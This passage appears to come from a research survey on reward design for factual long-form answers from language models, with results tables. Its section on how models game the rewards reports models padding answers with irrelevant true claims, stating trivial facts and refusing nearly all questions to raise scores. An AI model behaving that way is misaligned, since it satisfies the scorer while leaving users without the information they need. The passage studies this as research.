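The writer and the reward model now have the same gaps in knowledge. The writer makes most of its mistakes in those gaps, so the unfamiliar claims in the data mostly have low scores.

| Share of facts that were true | Supervised fine-tuning | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
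|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Plots of books and films | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The two reward models led to about the same number of true facts, so the conservative one helped by removing false claims. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the fine-tuned model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. After training with the conservative reward model, it described the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

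Shared gaps may not fully explain the gain. The conservative reward model also learned from text that resembled what it later scored, while GPT-3.5's answers may have differed in style. At 0.64, the average biographical fact is worth only 0.2 points, so writing a biography had only just become better than refusing.

### Scoring the share of supported claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did without a learned factuality model. They ran most of VeriScore's steps in parallel, which cut the time to check an answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. Evidence from web searches could then determine the reward for every answer:

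R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail and the third rewards relevance. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. The main model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1.

After this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average precision on six sets of questions rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. On biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%. DPO, with pairs chosen by the same checker, reached almost the same average precision, 67.8%. But a judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the original model's only 38% of the time, compared with 54% for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

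Unlike +2/−3, the first term has no fixed threshold for adding a claim. A new claim raises F/(T + 1) on average only if its chance of being supported exceeds the current value. A model with nine supported claims out of nine should add a tenth only if it is more than 90% likely to be supported. With two supported claims out of five, the value is 0.33, so adding a claim with a 40% chance of being supported raises it on average. Like F1, this term encourages riskier guesses about people the model knows little about.

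### One reward for the whole answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a simpler rule called a binary retrieval-augmented reward. Before training, they collect up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, a checking model compares the whole answer with passages from those pages. The reward is 0 if anything in the answer contradicts the passages and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" gets a 1. Because the checker doesn't split the answer into claims, it runs two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

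The table applies the three rewards to the ten candidate facts about the architect, using the same chances as before. It leaves out the detail and relevance terms and assumes that the web pages contradict every wrong fact.

| Answer | +2/−3 per fact | F/(T + 1) | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best four facts | 7.0 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Best seven facts | 8.5 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
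| All ten facts | 2.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 |

The all-or-nothing reward is highest for a refusal. What can preserve the known facts is a second part of the training objective, a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of this penalty, r the reward and π₀ the original model's probability for an answer y to prompt x, the ideal result of training is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

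In theory, training multiplies the probability of every answer without a contradiction by the same factor, so these answers stay as likely relative to one another as they were before. If the original model wrote accurate partial biographies more often than it refused, the trained model would too. Actual training only approximates this, and for a person not seen in training, the model has to rely on its own signs of uncertainty.

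Like a question-level label, this reward is a single mark for a whole text, but it is given after the model has chosen which facts to include. A label instead sets the target, either a full answer or a refusal, before the model writes. Of the four drafts about the architect, the one with the invented awards gets 0 and the other three get 1, so training makes the model less likely to include the awards, even though the reward doesn't identify them as the error.

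Chen, Asai and colleagues found this kind of selective omission in Qwen3-8B's biographies. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Under the +2/−3 scoring, the average score rises from −46 to about +2.

Luo and colleagues compared both kinds of reward with whole-answer abstention training. The table gives average F1, out of 100, over their five sets of long factual questions.

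| Model | Before training | Abstention training | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards scored within 0.7 points of each other for every model, and abstention training was at least 21 points behind both. Letting a model choose its own content mattered far more than having the reward count claims. But the two smallest Qwen models gained little or nothing from either reward, and Calibration-Aware Generation beat both rewards on all four models.

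Chen, Asai and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the all-or-nothing reward, measuring errors instead of F1. On two sets of long answers, it cut Qwen3-8B's share of wrong claims from 61.9% to 37.5%, while a VeriScore reward cut it to 40.6%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the model's score stayed near 54 with the all-or-nothing reward and fell to 42 with VeriScore. But the VeriScore reward they describe had no relevance term, which probably put it at a disadvantage.

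A stricter version of the all-or-nothing rule had a greater drawback. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave an answer a reward of 1 only if none of its sentences was contradicted or unsupported. The share of Qwen3-4B's answers that met this standard rose from 21% to 41%, but the average share of a checklist of wanted points that its answers covered fell from 46% to 33%. For a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, coverage fell from 36% to 16%.

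A model also learns little from all-or-nothing rewards when it very rarely succeeds. In closed-book biographies, Qwen3-4B met the standard less than 1% of the time after every kind of training tested. If every draft in a group earns 0, each reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing. A ten-fact draft about the architect has a 0.2% chance of containing no errors, so a group of eight such drafts would have no successes 98% of the time. Scoring each fact would still distinguish a draft with two errors from one with five.

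Even then, GRPO usually applies one total score to the whole draft, so the correct profession in a bad draft becomes less likely along with the invented awards. FactAlign adds a training signal for each sentence. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retested it and four other methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* The published FactAlign model made 19% fewer unsupported claims than its base model and 6% more supported ones. When they retrained a smaller model without the general-purpose data, its F1 fell.

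### Claims with a stated confidence

CURE, the method that Liu and Wang describe in *Think Through Uncertainty*, has the model list its claims and give each a confidence between 0 and 1. A program removes claims below a threshold, and the model writes the final answer from the rest, with the confidence beside each claim. Training has three stages:

1. **Format.** The model imitates examples in which another model has corrected the confidences, using VeriScore's verdicts. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, possible to check and consistent with the model's reasoning.
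2. **Calibration.** DPO compares two versions of the same claims. The better version has lower confidence in the wrong claims and higher confidence in the right ones.
3. **Factuality.** GRPO rewards the claims themselves.

The reward in the third stage is

r = Σ(zₖ − ε)

where zₖ is 1 if claim k is correct and 0 if it isn't. With ε = 0.6, a correct claim earns 0.4 and a wrong one loses 0.6. These are exactly one-fifth of Kang and colleagues' +2 and −3, so the break-even chance is again 0.6. If the list fails the format or relevance requirements, the whole answer scores −1. The reward applies only to the words of the claims, and training ignores the tokens that express confidence, so this stage gives the model no direct reason to inflate its ratings.

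Liu and Wang also tried rewarding correctness and calibration together by adding 1 − (zₖ − pₖ)² for each claim, where pₖ is the stated confidence. About 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9. If 90% of claims are correct, stating a confidence of 1 for every claim loses an average of only 0.1 points per claim compared with perfect ratings. Replacing a wrong claim with a correct one gains at least a full point, so differences in content outweigh the signal about confidence.

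The share of correct claims in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's biographies was 45.7%. With a threshold of 0.8, it was 49.2% after the first stage of training, 64.7% after the second and 65.9% after the third. Most of the improvement came with calibration in the second stage. The fact-by-fact reward in the third stage added 1.2 percentage points on biographies, 1.9 on FactBench (a set of questions that often cause errors) and 0.4 on LongFact.

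The confidences were still too high on biographies, since only about two-thirds of the claims rated 0.8 or above were correct. They also separated true claims from false ones no better than the original model's token probabilities did (AUROC of 0.676 versus 0.691). For Qwen3-4B, only 24.6% of biographical claims were correct after all three stages.

The paper's headline gain on biographies, 39.9%, compares its 65.9% precision with the 47.1% that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report. But the original Llama model scored 25.9% in their evaluation and 45.7% in this paper's. The two papers evidently measure precision differently, so the rise from 45.7% to 65.9% is the safer comparison.

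Developers can change the threshold without retraining, but they have to fix ε before training. Liu and Wang got the best balance of accuracy and recall with ε = 0.6. At ε = 1, where a correct claim earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, the model became too cautious.

### How models game the rewards

A model can raise its reward without writing a better biography, often most easily by writing less. Chen, Asai and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward produced brief, uninformative answers when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak (β = 0.001). Tripling the penalty prevented this. Wang, Yang and colleagues had to penalise very short answers because one model's responses shrank sharply within a few training steps.

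GRPO itself can push a model towards refusing. It usually takes the difference between each draft's reward and the group average, then divides it by the group's standard deviation. So in a group of seven wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal gets the same boost whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 3. *KARL* (2026), which studies short questions, finds that groups containing only errors and refusals dominate what the model learns about abstaining. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

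KnowRL, a training method for short questions, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for an error. Answering earns more than refusing, on average, only if the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds. When Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL, four of their runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of the time, although a run with a preparatory stage and a lower learning rate refused only 0.2%. The published KnowRL model refused 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its score still rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the score leaves out refusals.

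A model can also score well by stating trivial facts. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that VeriScore training led to more general statements and fewer informative details. "She worked on buildings" counts as much as a correct birth year and is much less likely to be wrong. A reward could instead weight each claim by how much it narrows the possibilities, as Goren and colleagues do when they measure coverage, but none of these rewards does this.

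A model can also pad an answer with true statements about something else. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early model from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The same problem appears in their tests of different rewards.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Judge prefers it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
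| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| F/(T + 1) only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| With detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| With relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| With both (λ = μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward with the best precision and the second-highest number of supported claims produced the answers the judge preferred least. Adding relevance to the reward helped, but padding an answer can still raise its reward. If 10 of an answer's 20 claims are supported, F/(T + 1) is 0.48. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises it to 0.65, a gain of 0.17, while losing the judge's preference lowers the reward by only 0.1.

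Checklists make padding less useful, because a fact earns credit only if it covers a point on the list. Wang, Yang and colleagues had two language models list the points that a good answer to each question should cover. Their best-balanced reward weights full support at 0.5, coverage of the checklist at 0.4 and a judge's preference at 0.1. After training with this reward, 27% of Qwen3-4B's answers were fully supported and coverage was 50%, both better than before. Rewarding coverage alone raised coverage to 55%, but only 10% of answers were then fully supported. A checklist can also leave out important points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that met more of the listed criteria but lost to its original version when judges compared the answers without the list.

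Claims that the checker can't verify cause opposite problems for the two main rewards. With a VeriScore reward, the model learns to leave out an architect's real awards if they are poorly documented. A reward that penalises only contradictions doesn't penalise an invented award if no web page contradicts it, which is likely for an obscure architect. In Song and colleagues' sample, VeriScore would penalise 45% of the claims, and a perfect contradiction check would penalise fewer than 3%.

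Some of VeriScore's rejections are wrong. In a study by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Under the +2/−3 scoring, a checker that rejected a fifth of true claims would raise the break-even chance from 0.6 to 0.75, so the model would learn to omit facts worth stating.

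### A retest with less training

Amatya and colleagues also retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, using about a tenth of the original training steps and updating only a small set of added weights. In their first run, which left out the relevance term, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9% and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. A second run with the full reward gave similar results. Neither run reproduced the published gains, but there was too little training to refute them.

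The full reward still gave higher scores to biographies with more true but irrelevant claims. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained at least one such claim, which was at the low end of the range for methods that wrote long answers. However, this short run doesn't show that training made these claims more common.

In a comparison of all five training methods on the same Llama model and test questions, this reward gave the only significant F1 gain. The gain was small, from 0.325 to 0.342, and appeared on biographies after a judge model had removed irrelevant claims. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered measured precision by about 20 percentage points, a larger change than any of the five methods produced.
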